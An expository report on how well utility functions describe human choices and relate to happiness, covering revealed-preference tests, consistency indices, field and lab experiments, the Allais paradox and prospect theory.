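# How well rough utility functions describe human behaviour, and how closely they follow happiness

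## What the claim says and what would count against it

A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, such that the person chooses the available option with the highest number. Economists use these functions to describe shoppers, workers and investors. The claim is that people often choose as if they were maximising one roughly consistent utility function, though hardly anyone thinks they carry such a function in their heads. A second part of the claim is that people often choose what they expect to make them happier.

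That belief has four parts, and different evidence bears on each.

1. A person's choices are nearly consistent, so that a single ranking of the options could account for almost all of them. Frequent contradictions would count against this: tea over coffee, coffee over juice, then juice over tea, with nothing else changed.
2. A utility function fitted to some of a person's choices predicts their choices in new settings. This fails if a cruder guess, such as "they will do what most people do", predicts just as well.
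3. People choose what they expect to make them happier. Cases where someone knowingly picks the option they expect to enjoy less count against it.
4. What people choose does make them happier than the alternative would have. This fails if similar people who ended up with the alternative are just as happy.

Each part of the claim can hold while the next fails. A shopper might buy groceries for years without making contradictory choices, yet a utility function fitted to those purchases might be useless for predicting which pension the same shopper will pick. A new parent will predictably get up at three in the morning, but hardly expects to enjoy it. The economists Kimball and Willis (2023), in *Utility and Happiness*, think such cases are common. They say people often give up a pleasant state of mind day after day for some other goal, knowingly and without regret. And a couple may buy a bigger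 house further from work because they expect to be happier there, and be wrong. The forum post *My main problem with utilitarianism* extends this worry to whole economies, claiming that they supply people with orders of magnitude more of what they want than their ancestors had, without making them much happier.

### From preferences to numbers

The idea of consistency has an exact form. A preference ordering ranks the options from a person's point of view, and it has to meet two conditions, or axioms:

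- Completeness: for any two options A and B, the person prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then they like A at least as much as C.

If a person can rank a finite list of options, numbering them from the bottom up is enough to give a utility function. This function is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is an exact test of whether some well-behaved function of this kind fits a person's choices from budgets.

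Gambles call for more structure. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern applied the same two axioms to lotteries over outcomes and added two others:

- Continuity: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, then there is some probability p at which they are indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if the person prefers A to B, they also prefer "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C is and for any p above zero.

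Someone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes. Those choices determine the utilities except for the zero point and the size of the unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Suppose Ana prefers going to a concert to going out to dinner, and prefers going out to dinner to staying at home. The ordinal utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1. To find her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, we set the concert at 1 and home at 0, then offer her a choice between dinner for certain and a gamble between the other two. If she is indifferent when the chance of the concert is 80%, dinner has a utility of 0.8. Ben ranks the three evenings in the same order but is indifferent at 30%, so for him dinner has a utility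 of 0.3. The same ordinal utilities represent both people's preferences, but their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities differ. These predict that if each is offered dinner or a coin toss between the concert and home, which has an expected utility of 0.5, Ana will take the dinner and Ben will take the toss.

Ana's 0.8 is based only on which gambles she accepts, so we can't read it as four fifths of the happiness of a concert. Kimball and Willis warn against a similar mistake with the whole expected-utility score. Applying any increasing transformation to that score leaves the preferences the same, so it is not a natural measure of how well off a person is.

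### How "utility" came to mean choice

Confusing utility with happiness is understandable, because utility used to mean something people feel. Jeremy Bentham, writing in the 1780s, judged actions by their tendency to increase or diminish happiness and called this the principle of utility. He then defined utility more broadly, as the tendency to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", which he thought all came to the same thing. A century later Francis Edgeworth still took utility to mean pleasure, and imagined a "hedonimeter" that would record it from moment to moment.

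Economists gave this up in the 1930s. Lionel Robbins, and then John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen, rebuilt the theory on the order of preferences alone. Paul Samuelson then based it on revealed preference, a preference inferred from what someone chose when they could have afforded other options. According to Kimball and Willis, this settled the meaning of "utility" for economists, but introductory courses still teach diminishing marginal utility by asking students how happy they would feel consuming different amounts of things. Psychologists meanwhile developed their own measure of happiness, which amounts to asking people to rate how they feel right now on a scale from one to seven.

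Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, called the weight of an outcome in a decision its decision utility, and how the outcome feels its experienced utility, which people can report either at the time or looking back. This report uses three terms. Decision utility is the value an option must have for a person if we read their choices as maximising something. Predicted happiness is how happy or satisfied the person expects the option to make them. Experienced happiness is how happy or satisfied they are once they live with it. The three need not agree. For the couple with the bigger house, an observer infers decision utility from the purchase, could have asked about predicted happiness the day before, and has to wait a year or so to ask about experienced happiness.

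### Why an unrestricted claim is empty

If any function can count as a utility function, everyone must have one. Whatever a person did, they maximised the function that scores that action 1 and everything else they could have done 0. The same method works for a miser, a gambler or a rock that stays where it is. This proves that utility functions can represent any behaviour, which may be useful for comparing very different agents. But one can assign these scores only after the event, so they give no reason to expect one action over another.

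A less obvious version of the same escape is to redescribe the options. Someone who swaps an orange for an apple on Monday and an apple for an orange on Tuesday seems inconsistent, but not if "an apple on Monday" and "an apple on Tuesday" are different things to want. Commenters debated this at length under *Against utility functions*, a 2014 post by Qiaochu on the forum LessWrong. One said that every real-life circular preference they could think of was simply a preference for A at one time and B at another, and that they had never had a satisfactory answer about what would count as a genuine violation. Another gave the example of a robot car built to drive as many miles as possible. It needs fuel when its tank is empty and has no use for fuel when the tank is full, which isn't a contradiction. Someone who repeatedly paid to swap the same two fruits without eating either would look much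 less consistent.

The person who wants a relationship when single and wants to be single when in one falls between these. A commenter suggested asking whether that person endorses the pattern. A sceptic asked how it differs from alternating between sleep and waking, which nobody thinks irrational. Behaviour alone will not settle this, because the observer has to decide what counts as the same option before seeing the choices, and then keep to that decision.

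Keeping the options stable gives the claim content, and so does limiting the number of adjustable parameters. Economists have begun to measure how restrictive such limits are. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, generate random hypothetical data sets that meet mild conditions, such as that people prefer more money to less, and test how well a model can fit them. If a model fits almost all of them well, it is not restrictive, and its good fit to real data is weak evidence for it. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) builds on that work and separates how much a theory's mathematical form contributes from how much the parameter values it treats as likely contribute. A theory that allows only one set of values is as restrictive as a theory can be, whatever its form, because it makes one definite prediction. The function that scores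 1 for whatever happened is the least restrictive, since it has in effect a free parameter for every choice.

The most direct safeguard is to fit the function to some choices and test it on others that had no part in the fitting.

The happiness half of the claim can be tested in a different way, because happiness has its own measure. Kahneman and Thaler (2006), in *Anomalies*, asked whether people's choices maximise their experience of the outcomes, and concluded that this testable version of utility maximisation is false. Much of the research they reviewed concerns whether people forecast accurately, or at least without bias, how outcomes will feel, as any such maximiser must.

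### The dispute over whether people have utility functions

Kaj Sotala started a similar argument on LessWrong in 2010, four years before Qiaochu's post, with *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*. Sotala did not deny that some "insanely complex" function could reproduce a person's preferences, but doubted that it was the most useful model of them. Utility functions suit an artificial agent whose designers want it to be predictable and to have stable preferences, but people are not like that. Sotala quoted the philosopher Tim van Gelder's complaint that utility theories treat values as static and offer no serious account of how people deliberate.

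Sotala's suggested replacement was decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. It starts from expected utility and adds mechanisms one at a time. A person's attention wanders between the possible outcomes of each action, and this builds up preferences for the actions until one crosses a threshold and the person acts on it. Past experience can give an action a head start, so a low threshold, as under time pressure, favours the status quo, while a high one gives the better option more time to win. Expected utility theory does not include any effect of deliberation time.

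The defenders answered that a model is worth using if it predicts better than its rivals. One of them argued that microeconomics does quite well with a very simple picture of people responding to incentives. The examples included demand falling when prices rise and rent controls causing shortages. Another commenter found the first prediction trivial and disputed several of the other examples. Sotala then conceded that a utility function can be a useful simplified model in certain situations, as long as people don't apply it indiscriminately.

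Both sides had a point, but neither had the evidence to settle the matter. Falling demand is weak support for utility functions in particular. Someone who picks at random among the baskets they can afford will also, on average, buy less of a good when its price rises, because fewer of the baskets with a lot of it are still affordable. Each stage in the construction of decision field theory contains the previous one as a special case, so the full theory can fit anything that plain expected utility fits, and more. A fair test is therefore whether it predicts new choices better. Sotala, who had come across the theory two days earlier, offered no such comparison.

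Others defended the axioms as advice. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, also on LessWrong, includes the familiar warning that violating them can turn a person into a money pump. In the simplest case, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a little for each swap and ends up back at the start, poorer. A reader of Sotala's post asked why nobody on the forum had grown rich this way, then answered that most people ignore clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick. So the rarity of such exploitation is not much evidence that people's preferences are consistent.

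Qiaochu's own objection was that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rests on hidden assumptions, including that an agent knows probabilities exactly and can calculate utilities in time to act. A commenter replied that a machine that explicitly computes its utilities would need these assumptions, but the theorem does not. The reply seems right for a claim about how people choose. How the brain arrives at a choice matters only if its shortcuts change what the person picks, which they may often do.

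### What a leak would be

A leaky abstraction is a description that works until the details it hides start to matter. The programmer Joel Spolsky introduced the phrase in a 2002 essay, *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, which states that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." His main example is two protocols that carry messages over the internet. The lower one, IP, may lose, reorder or garble what it carries. The upper one, TCP, checks what arrives and resends whatever went missing, so a programmer can treat the connection as reliable. But TCP can do nothing about a severed cable, and everything becomes very slow on an overloaded network. The programmer then has to know about the layer underneath.

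The essay's SQL example is closer to human choice. In SQL, a database language, a user states which records they want and leaves the method of finding them to the software. The wording of a query isn't supposed to matter, yet some queries run thousands of times slower than logically equivalent ones. A utility function is likewise meant to hide the wording of an offer, the order of the options, the chooser's tiredness and how long they had to think. It leaks whenever one of these changes what a person picks from the same options. The happiness half of the claim also leaks when decision utility is used as a measure of happiness and the person has misjudged how the option will feel. An observer who sees only the choice may be unable to tell that mistake from a preference.

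The metaphor could again make the claim impossible to test, because if all abstractions leak, a defender can explain every failure as one more leak. The claim should therefore be judged by how large the leaks are and whether anyone can predict where they will occur. Most emails arrive, for example, and engineers know roughly what stops the rest. If a utility function predicted new choices no better than a guess based on what most people do, that would be a failure of the abstraction rather than a leak in it.

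## How nearly people's choices fit one utility function

Economists usually test whether a person's choices are consistent by looking at how that person spends money. Prices and a budget determine what the person could have bought, so each purchase also shows what they turned down. Choices made under different budgets may contradict each other. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that only one kind of contradiction can prevent a utility function from fitting all of a person's choices.

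### Testing choices from budgets

Suppose a person spends 10 euros a week on apples and pears. In the first week, apples cost 1 euro a kilo and pears cost 2, and the person buys 2 kilos of apples and 4 of pears. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and the person buys 4 kilos of apples and 2 of pears. Each week, the person could have bought the other week's combination for 8 euros and had 2 euros left.

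One bundle is revealed preferred to another if the person bought it when the other cost no more. The preference is strict if the other cost less, because the person could have bought the other bundle plus a little extra. By transitivity, if A is revealed preferred to B and B to C, then A is also revealed preferred to C. GARP rules out any chain of these preferences that leads from a bundle back to itself and includes a strict preference. The two weeks of fruit purchases form such a chain, so they violate GARP.

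Afriat's theorem is that some well-behaved utility function fits a finite set of choices from budgets if they satisfy GARP, and that none does if they violate it. "Well-behaved" means, above all, that more is better, which rules out the empty function that scores every bundle the same. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a short proof that also shows how to build the function. For each choice t we look for a utility u_t and a positive number λ_t, roughly the value of an extra euro on that occasion, such that for every pair of choices s and t:

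u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of bundle s at prices t − amount spent on occasion t)

Such numbers exist exactly when GARP holds. The utility of any bundle is then the smallest value of the right-hand side across the observed choices, with that bundle in the place of s. The bundle bought on occasion t gets utility u_t. Any other bundle the person could have afforded then has a cost difference of zero or less, so its utility is at most u_t, which makes the actual purchase a best choice. No such numbers exist for the fruit buyer. The two inequalities are u_2 ≤ u_1 − 2λ_1 and u_1 ≤ u_2 − 2λ_2, and adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

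A second shopper faces the same prices and spends 5 euros on each fruit every week, buying (5,2.5) and then (2.5,5). Each bundle would have cost 12.5 euros in the other week, so the choices don't contradict each other. Setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities. For a kilos of apples and b of pears, the resulting utility function is the smaller of a + 2b − 10 and 2a + b − 10. The utility function ab also fits these purchases. If pears rise to 3 euros while apples cost 1, the first function predicts 10 kilos of apples and no pears, and the second predicts 5 kilos of apples and about 1.7 of pears. Passing GARP shows that at least one utility function fits, but many different ones may fit the same finite data, as Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality*.

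Most of the experiments below offer only two goods, so any violation of GARP they find includes a pair of choices that contradict each other directly, as the fruit buyer's do. Detecting a circular preference with no such pair, for example tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, would take a test with at least three goods.

### Measuring the size of a contradiction

A single slip in a hundred choices is enough to violate GARP, so researchers also measure how far the choices are from satisfying it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, use four indices, shown below for the fruit buyer.

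- The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is 0.8. To find it, we multiply every budget by the same number e, and count a purchase as preferred only to bundles that fit within the smaller budget. While e is above 0.8, each budget is more than 8 euros and would still buy the other bundle with money to spare. At 0.8 nothing is left over, so neither preference is strict and GARP holds.
- The money pump index is 20%. A trader could buy (2,4) for 8 euros at the second week's prices and sell it to the person for 10 at the first week's, then buy (4,2) for 8 at the first week's prices and sell it for 10 at the second's. The profit is 4 euros on total spending of 20. When a person has several such contradictions, the index averages over them.
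- The minimum cost index is 10%. Ignoring either of the two revealed preferences would break the cycle. Each reflects a cost difference of 2 euros, which is a tenth of total spending.
- The Houtman–Maks index is 1/2. It is the largest share of the choices that are consistent with one another, and here we have to drop one of the two.

The CCEI depends on the worst contradictions, while the Houtman–Maks index counts how many choices must be removed to make the rest consistent, however little money is involved. The minimum cost index responds to both the number and the size of the contradictions. In practice these indices rank people similarly, with an average correlation between pairs of indices of 0.81 among Chen and colleagues' participants.

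Most studies report the CCEI, which is easy to misread. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain a score of 0.9 in terms of wasted money. It means that, for some well-behaved utility function, the person could not on any occasion have saved much more than 10% of what they spent and been just as well off. They may have come close to wasting that much only once, so the score doesn't mean that they lose a tenth of their income to inconsistency.

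Small violations may also occur because people can't notice small differences. Someone who can't tell 200 grams of cheese from 205 may be indifferent at each small step from a small piece to a large one, yet clearly prefer the large one. Dziewulski (2021), in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, models such a person as choosing any option whose utility is not noticeably below that of the best available. Their clear preferences are transitive even though their indifferences need not be, and an observer can still use their choices to learn about the underlying utility function and predict new choices. If most violations are of this kind, the utility function is a slightly imprecise description of the person rather than a wrong one.

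### Why a score needs a benchmark

Even a perfect score may be weak evidence that someone's choices are consistent, because a few purchases may not be enough to expose an inconsistent person. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) compares a consumer who makes ten shopping trips without violating any of the conditions to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing every answer.

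Whether choices can contradict each other depends on the budgets as much as on the number of choices. If prices stay the same and a household spends 50 euros one month and 80 the next, it could not have afforded the second month's shopping in the first month, so the two purchases can't contradict each other, whatever it buys. Contradictions are possible only when budgets cross, so that each allows something the other does not.

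The usual remedy is to give the same budgets to simulated people who choose at random. Stephen Bronars proposed this in 1987, with every allocation on the budget line equally likely. If the simulated people also score 0.95, a real person's 0.95 does not show that they choose more consistently than someone choosing at random. Without such a comparison, researchers have had to pick a pass mark, and they have not agreed on one. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Hal Varian suggested 0.95 but admitted that this was mainly for sentimental reasons. Others have used 0.90 or 0.99.

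Bronars's random chooser can also behave unrealistically, buying almost nothing but meat one month and almost nothing but vegetables the next. Cherchye and colleagues instead compare a person's real purchases with shuffled versions of them. Their permutation test takes the proportions in which the person bought the goods on each occasion and shuffles them among the budgets, which stay the same. It then calculates the CCEI for the shuffled purchases and repeats the process thousands of times. If the person's proportions had nothing to do with prices or income, every order would be equally likely, so the real score would be unlikely to be among the highest. Researchers treat the person as an approximate utility maximiser only if fewer than 5% of the shuffled scores are higher than the real one.

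We can try this on the fruit buyer, who bought apples and pears in the ratio 1:2 and then 2:1. Swapping the ratios while still spending 10 euros a week gives (5,2.5) and (2.5,5). These are the second shopper's purchases, which have a CCEI of 1, so the fruit buyer would have scored higher by choosing the ratios in the other order. Two purchases allow only two orders, far too few for a statistical test, but 20 or more allow an enormous number.

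This test assumes that people choose at random unless the data show otherwise, so some consistent people will fail it. For example, someone may sensibly want meat and vegetables in nearly fixed proportions, whatever they cost. Shuffling their purchases changes almost nothing, so the shuffled scores are about as high as the real one. Failing the test means only that the data can't distinguish the person from a random chooser, not that they choose at random.

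### A test on 1,182 Dutch adults

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) ran one of the largest experiments of this kind, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014 as *Who Is (More) Rational?*. They recruited 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, each person divided points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out only one of them, with equal chances. The rounds differed in how many points people could put in either account and how many they had to give up in one to gain a point in the other. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid the person a quarter of a euro for each point they had won in it.

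The mean CCEI was 0.881, compared with an average of 0.659 for simulated people choosing at random on such budgets. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with only about 5% of the simulated ones. However, only 45.2% of participants scored above Varian's threshold of 0.95, and only 22.8% had no violations. Choi and colleagues found that, on average, about 22 of a person's 25 choices were consistent with one another. Most people were therefore much closer to perfect consistency than to chance. These scores measure only how well a single ranking of the allocations fits a person's choices. Expected utility is a stricter requirement, and Echenique, Imai and Saito found that many people in such experiments fit utility maximisation but not expected utility.

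To see whether consistency in a computer experiment was related to behaviour outside it, Choi and colleagues compared each household's wealth, excluding pensions, with the consistency score of the person who dealt most with its finances. Among households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structures, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more wealth. The main estimate, from 517 households, was 18%.

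This is a correlation, and people with more money may get more practice at dividing it between investments. But the estimate hardly changed when Choi and colleagues controlled for past income, willingness to take risks, conscientiousness and expected lifespan, and a three-question reasoning test accounted for only a little of it. People with higher scores in the experiment were also more likely to own a home, which the Dutch tax system strongly favoured. Choi and colleagues concluded that the experiment had measured an ability to make good decisions that carries over from one area of life to another.

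### The same shoppers in an experiment and at the supermarket

If consistency is a general ability, people who are consistent in an experiment should also be consistent when they shop. Chen and colleagues tested this with a retail company that runs more than 400 supermarkets in southern China. They found 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in every month of 2019 and 2020, and 1,055 of them took part in an experiment at a nearby store. It was much like the Dutch one, with 22 choices between two accounts and 11 possible allocations per choice. To score consistency in the supermarket, they treated each of the 24 months as one choice between meat and vegetables.

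The average scores were almost the same, with a mean CCEI of 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but people who scored higher in one did not tend to score higher in the other. The correlation between a person's two scores was −0.01 for the CCEI and between −0.01 and 0.05 for the other three indices, and none of these was statistically significant. With this many people, a correlation of about 0.06 would have been significant, so any relationship between the two scores is probably very weak.

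The two settings differed much more on the permutation test, which distinguished 77% of people from random choosers at the 5% level in the experiment but only 23% in the supermarket. Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment on 302 other customers, who divided money between two accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. The table compares all five results with the scores of simulated people who chose at random from the same budgets.

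| Choices | Mean CCEI | Mean CCEI of random choosers | Distinguishable from random at 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, first experiment | 0.941 | 0.635 | 77% |
| Meat and vegetables, supermarket | 0.946 | 0.847 | 23% |
| Two accounts, second experiment | 0.943 | 0.635 | 86% |
| Self and stranger, second experiment | 0.927 | 0.572 | 79% |
| Ham and tomatoes, second experiment | 0.950 | 0.773 | 44% |

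The high supermarket scores are compatible with that 23% because the budgets made high scores easy to get. Random choosers averaged 0.847 on them, so the real shoppers beat chance by about 0.10, compared with 0.31 in the experiment. The permutation test is harder to pass than this comparison suggests, because a household's shuffled purchases keep its own mix of meat and vegetables. If that mix varies little from month to month, the purchases will score well in almost any order. Outside supermarkets, too, high scores can accompany a low pass rate. The ham and tomatoes task produced the highest average score in the table, yet fewer than half of the participants passed.

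Chen and colleagues conclude that people choose more randomly in the supermarket than in the experiment. They may be right, but the 23% pass rate doesn't show how much more randomly. If every shopper had chosen at random, about 5% would have passed by luck, so at least some shoppers, probably close to a fifth, were responding to prices consistently. The rest might have chosen at random, or they might have chosen consistently but had budgets too similar over the 24 months for the test to show it. Cherchye and colleagues had found a similar gap with their own test, which 82% of people passed in an experiment on sharing money and 30% passed in real-life purchases.

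Supermarket records also leave more room for error. More than 90% of the shoppers in the first experiment lived in households of three or more, so one membership card may have covered several people's tastes. Chen and colleagues also had to calculate a single price for meat from what each customer bought, so switching from a cheap cut to an expensive one looks like a price rise. They still found no relationship between the two settings when they repeated the analysis using only pork and leafy vegetables, or using the same prices for everyone.

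Supermarket scores hardly predicted one another. A customer's consistency over 2018 and 2019 had a correlation of only 0.11 with their consistency over 2020 and 2021, and the correlations between different pairs of foods ranged from −0.05 to 0.17. Scores on the three tasks in the second experiment were more strongly correlated, at 0.25 to 0.41. A score this unstable could not correlate strongly with anything, so the result is weak evidence against a general ability. It is stronger evidence that a CCEI from someone's grocery shopping is a poor predictor of how consistent that person is elsewhere.

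Some of the supermarket contradictions arose because customers' tastes changed with the circumstances. For example, customers leaned more towards vegetables in spring. Chen and colleagues tested for such changes by measuring how much a customer's CCEI fell when two kinds of purchase were combined, and comparing this with the fall from combining two random halves of the same data. They found that tastes differed between spring and both autumn and winter, between mealtimes and other times of day, and between discounted and full-price goods. But the effects were tiny: combining discounted and full-price purchases lowered the CCEI by 0.033, against 0.030 for the random halves.

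Experience seems to help in both settings. People who went shopping on ten more days a month had supermarket scores about 0.02 higher. In the experiment, the average CCEI rose from 0.967 in the first 11 choices to 0.981 in the last 11. (Both are higher than the 0.941 for all 22, since fewer choices leave fewer chances for contradiction.)

### Age and schooling

Children's choices become fairly consistent by about age eleven. *GARP for Kids*, a 2001 paper by William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry, reports an experiment in which children and undergraduates chose between bundles of snacks and drinks. Seven-year-olds violated GARP often, but less often than random choosers would. Eleven-year-olds were about as consistent as the undergraduates. Consistency seems to fall in old age. In the Dutch experiment, the mean CCEI was 0.920 among people under 35 and 0.843 among those aged 65 or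 over, but comparing age groups at a single time can't separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations.

Better-educated people also scored higher in the Netherlands, which could mean that schooling makes people more consistent or that consistent people stay in school. An experiment in Malawi helps to separate these explanations. A randomly chosen group of girls in secondary school received a year of tuition support and a monthly cash stipend, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry. J-PAL's *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi* reports a sample of 2,812 girls from 83 classrooms in 33 public schools. Four years after the support, Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues measured how consistently the girls made choices about risk and about when to receive money. They reported in *Science* in 2018 that girls who had been offered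 the support scored higher.

Because chance decided who got the offer, the girls' earlier ability can't explain the difference. The programme provided both money and schooling, so the money might have mattered too. Chen and colleagues later found in the Malawi data that girls' scores for the two kinds of choice had a correlation of 0.51, higher than any they found between their own experimental tasks. These results suggest a skill that people can learn and use across similar problems, even if it doesn't carry over to buying vegetables.

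### Simple rules that pass the test

The second fruit shopper always spent half the money on apples and half on pears. A person can follow that rule without ranking any bundles or thinking about how much they like pears. Their purchases will still maximise the product of the two quantities, and so will satisfy GARP at any prices.

A person can get a perfect consistency score while following a bad rule. In the Dutch experiment, someone who put every point in the blue account would have had a CCEI of 1, as if only blue points mattered to them. But both accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever red points cost less, this person could have had the same chance of a larger prize by choosing red. Only 29 of the 1,182 participants almost always put everything in the same account. To catch milder versions of the mistake, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices,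 with the two accounts and their prices swapped. The combined choices should still be consistent if a person cares only about how much they might win, and not about the colour of the account. With the mirrored choices included, the mean CCEI fell from 0.881 to 0.733, so some of the consistency in the original scores came from choices that were hard to justify.

Chen and colleagues looked for another rule, choosing near the middle of the line whenever the two prices were similar. In their second experiment, about 26% of people did this when dividing money between accounts, and the same share did when dividing money with a stranger. Of those who chose the middle in the first task, 45% also did so in the second, compared with 20% of the others. Chen and colleagues think this is more likely because people used the same shortcut on two screens that looked alike than because people who dislike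 risk also like to share equally. Using the same shortcut would also help explain why scores in the experimental tasks were correlated.

*As If*, a 2024 working paper by Geoffroy de Clippel, Ryan Oprea and Kareen Rozen, studied people whose choices fit utility maximisation. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, these people often relied on rules of thumb that mimic the features of a utility function, and were not truly maximising one.

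Language models can also choose very consistently. In 2023 Yiting Chen and three members of Chen and colleagues' team gave budgets to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now several generations old. Andrews reports that its average CCEI was above 0.997 in each of four kinds of choice, higher than people's in comparable experiments, but adds that the tests involved only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets. As Andrews also stresses, such consistency doesn't limit what the choices are aimed at, so a system could score 1 while pursuing a terrible objective.

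People who follow simple rules may still choose as if they had a utility function, but that function may not predict what they do when the same options are presented differently. Suppose two people each divide their points evenly between a red and a blue account, and both have a CCEI of 1. The experimenter then splits the red account into two that always pay out together. A person who cares only about the possible winnings will still put half the points on red, while one who follows the rule "the same in every account" will now put two thirds there.

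## How well utility models predict risky and real-life choices

A person can rank gambles consistently and still violate expected utility. They can give any weight to a 1% chance and still satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), as long as they do so every time and prefer more money to less. Expected utility also requires independence, which means that a person's preference between two gambles should not depend on what the gambles have in common.

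### The Allais problem

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised two questions that many people answer in a way no expected utility function allows. People choose between A and B, and then between C and D.

| Option | 500 million francs | 100 million francs | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

A and B both include an 89% chance of 100 million. Replacing that with an 89% chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D as well, but many people choose A and D.

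We can again choose two of the utilities freely, so we give getting nothing a utility of 0 and getting 100 million a utility of 1. We call the utility of getting 500 million k.

- Choosing A over B means that 1 > 0.1k + 0.89, so k is below 1.1.
- Choosing D over C means that 0.1k > 0.11, so k is above 1.1.

No value of k satisfies both. Yet a single ranking fits these answers easily: A first, then B, D and C.

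Random slips don't explain the answers well either. The gap in expected utility between A and B is the same as the gap between C and D, so people who sometimes make mistakes should be equally likely to make one on either question. The opposite violation, B and C, should then be about as common as A and D. In a version with smaller prizes that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 59% of 75 people chose the equivalents of A and D, and nobody chose the equivalents of B and C.

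Other experiments have produced very different results. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko pooled 9,152 pairs of answers from 83 experiments and concluded that the Allais effect is fragile. It is likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when people see plain lists of probabilities rather than gambles in stages. In one laboratory experiment with small prizes, only 4 of 79 people violated expected utility in either direction when the prizes were hypothetical, and 6 of 74 when they were real.

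The way probability is shifted between prizes also matters. B moves 11 percentage points away from the middle prize, 10 to the top prize and only 1 to winning nothing. When experimenters divide those points evenly, choosing B and C tends to become the more common violation. Expected utility therefore predicts choices badly in Allais's own questions but quite well in some similar ones, and Blavatskyy and colleagues have identified several of the features that make the difference.

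### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, prospect theory, changes expected utility in two ways. People value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than their total wealth. They also weight outcomes by a distorted version of the probabilities. In the 1992 version, the value of gaining or losing x dollars is:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

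The 2.25 represents loss aversion, since it makes a loss count for more than twice as much as an equal gain. The weight on a probability p is:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Kahneman and Tversky estimated γ as 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Both values make small probabilities count for too much and large ones for too little.

A 10% chance of winning $25 is worth $2.50 on average. The weight w(0.1) is 0.186 and v(25) is 17.0, so the gamble has a value of 3.17. A certain gain of $3.70 has the same value, so the person should prefer the gamble to any smaller certain gain. The same calculation for three other gambles completes what Kahneman and Tversky called the fourfold pattern.

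| Gamble | Average payoff | Equivalent certain amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $25 | $2.50 | $3.70 |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | $22.50 | $16.99 |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$3.34 |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$18.71 |

The person seeks risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoids it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Loss aversion matters when a gamble mixes gains and losses. On these estimates, someone who could lose $10 on a coin toss would accept the bet only if they could win at least about $27.

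Probability weights can also account for the Allais answers. In option B, the top prize now has a weight of 0.186 and the middle prize has w(0.99) − w(0.1), which is 0.725. If k is the value of the top prize divided by that of the middle prize, choosing A requires k to be below about 1.47 and choosing D requires it to be above about 1.05, so any value in between fits both answers. However, the 1992 value function makes k about 4.1, which predicts B and D. Kahneman and Tversky had estimated that function from gambles for at most a few hundred dollars, and it has to be much flatter at sums in the millions to explain the Allais answers. Prospect theory can therefore fit the paradox but would not have predicted it from choices about small sums.

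### Expected utility and choices from budgets

Experiments in which people divide money between accounts offer a broader test, because Allais and those who followed him picked their questions to catch violations. But a single choice from a budget implies a preference over infinitely many alternatives. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020), in *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty*, showed that checking a finite number of them is enough. If someone chose payoffs of (2,4), (6,1) and (4,3) from three budgets, the test needs only the amounts 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Expected utility fits the choices if and only if these six amounts can be given increasing utilities that make each choice at least as good as every affordable combination of the six.

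Polisson and colleagues applied the method to three experiments with two accounts, including the Dutch experiment by Choi and colleagues. Around half of the people who passed GARP, with some allowance for error, also fitted expected utility. A model that reweights probabilities, as prospect theory does, could explain a significant part of the rest.

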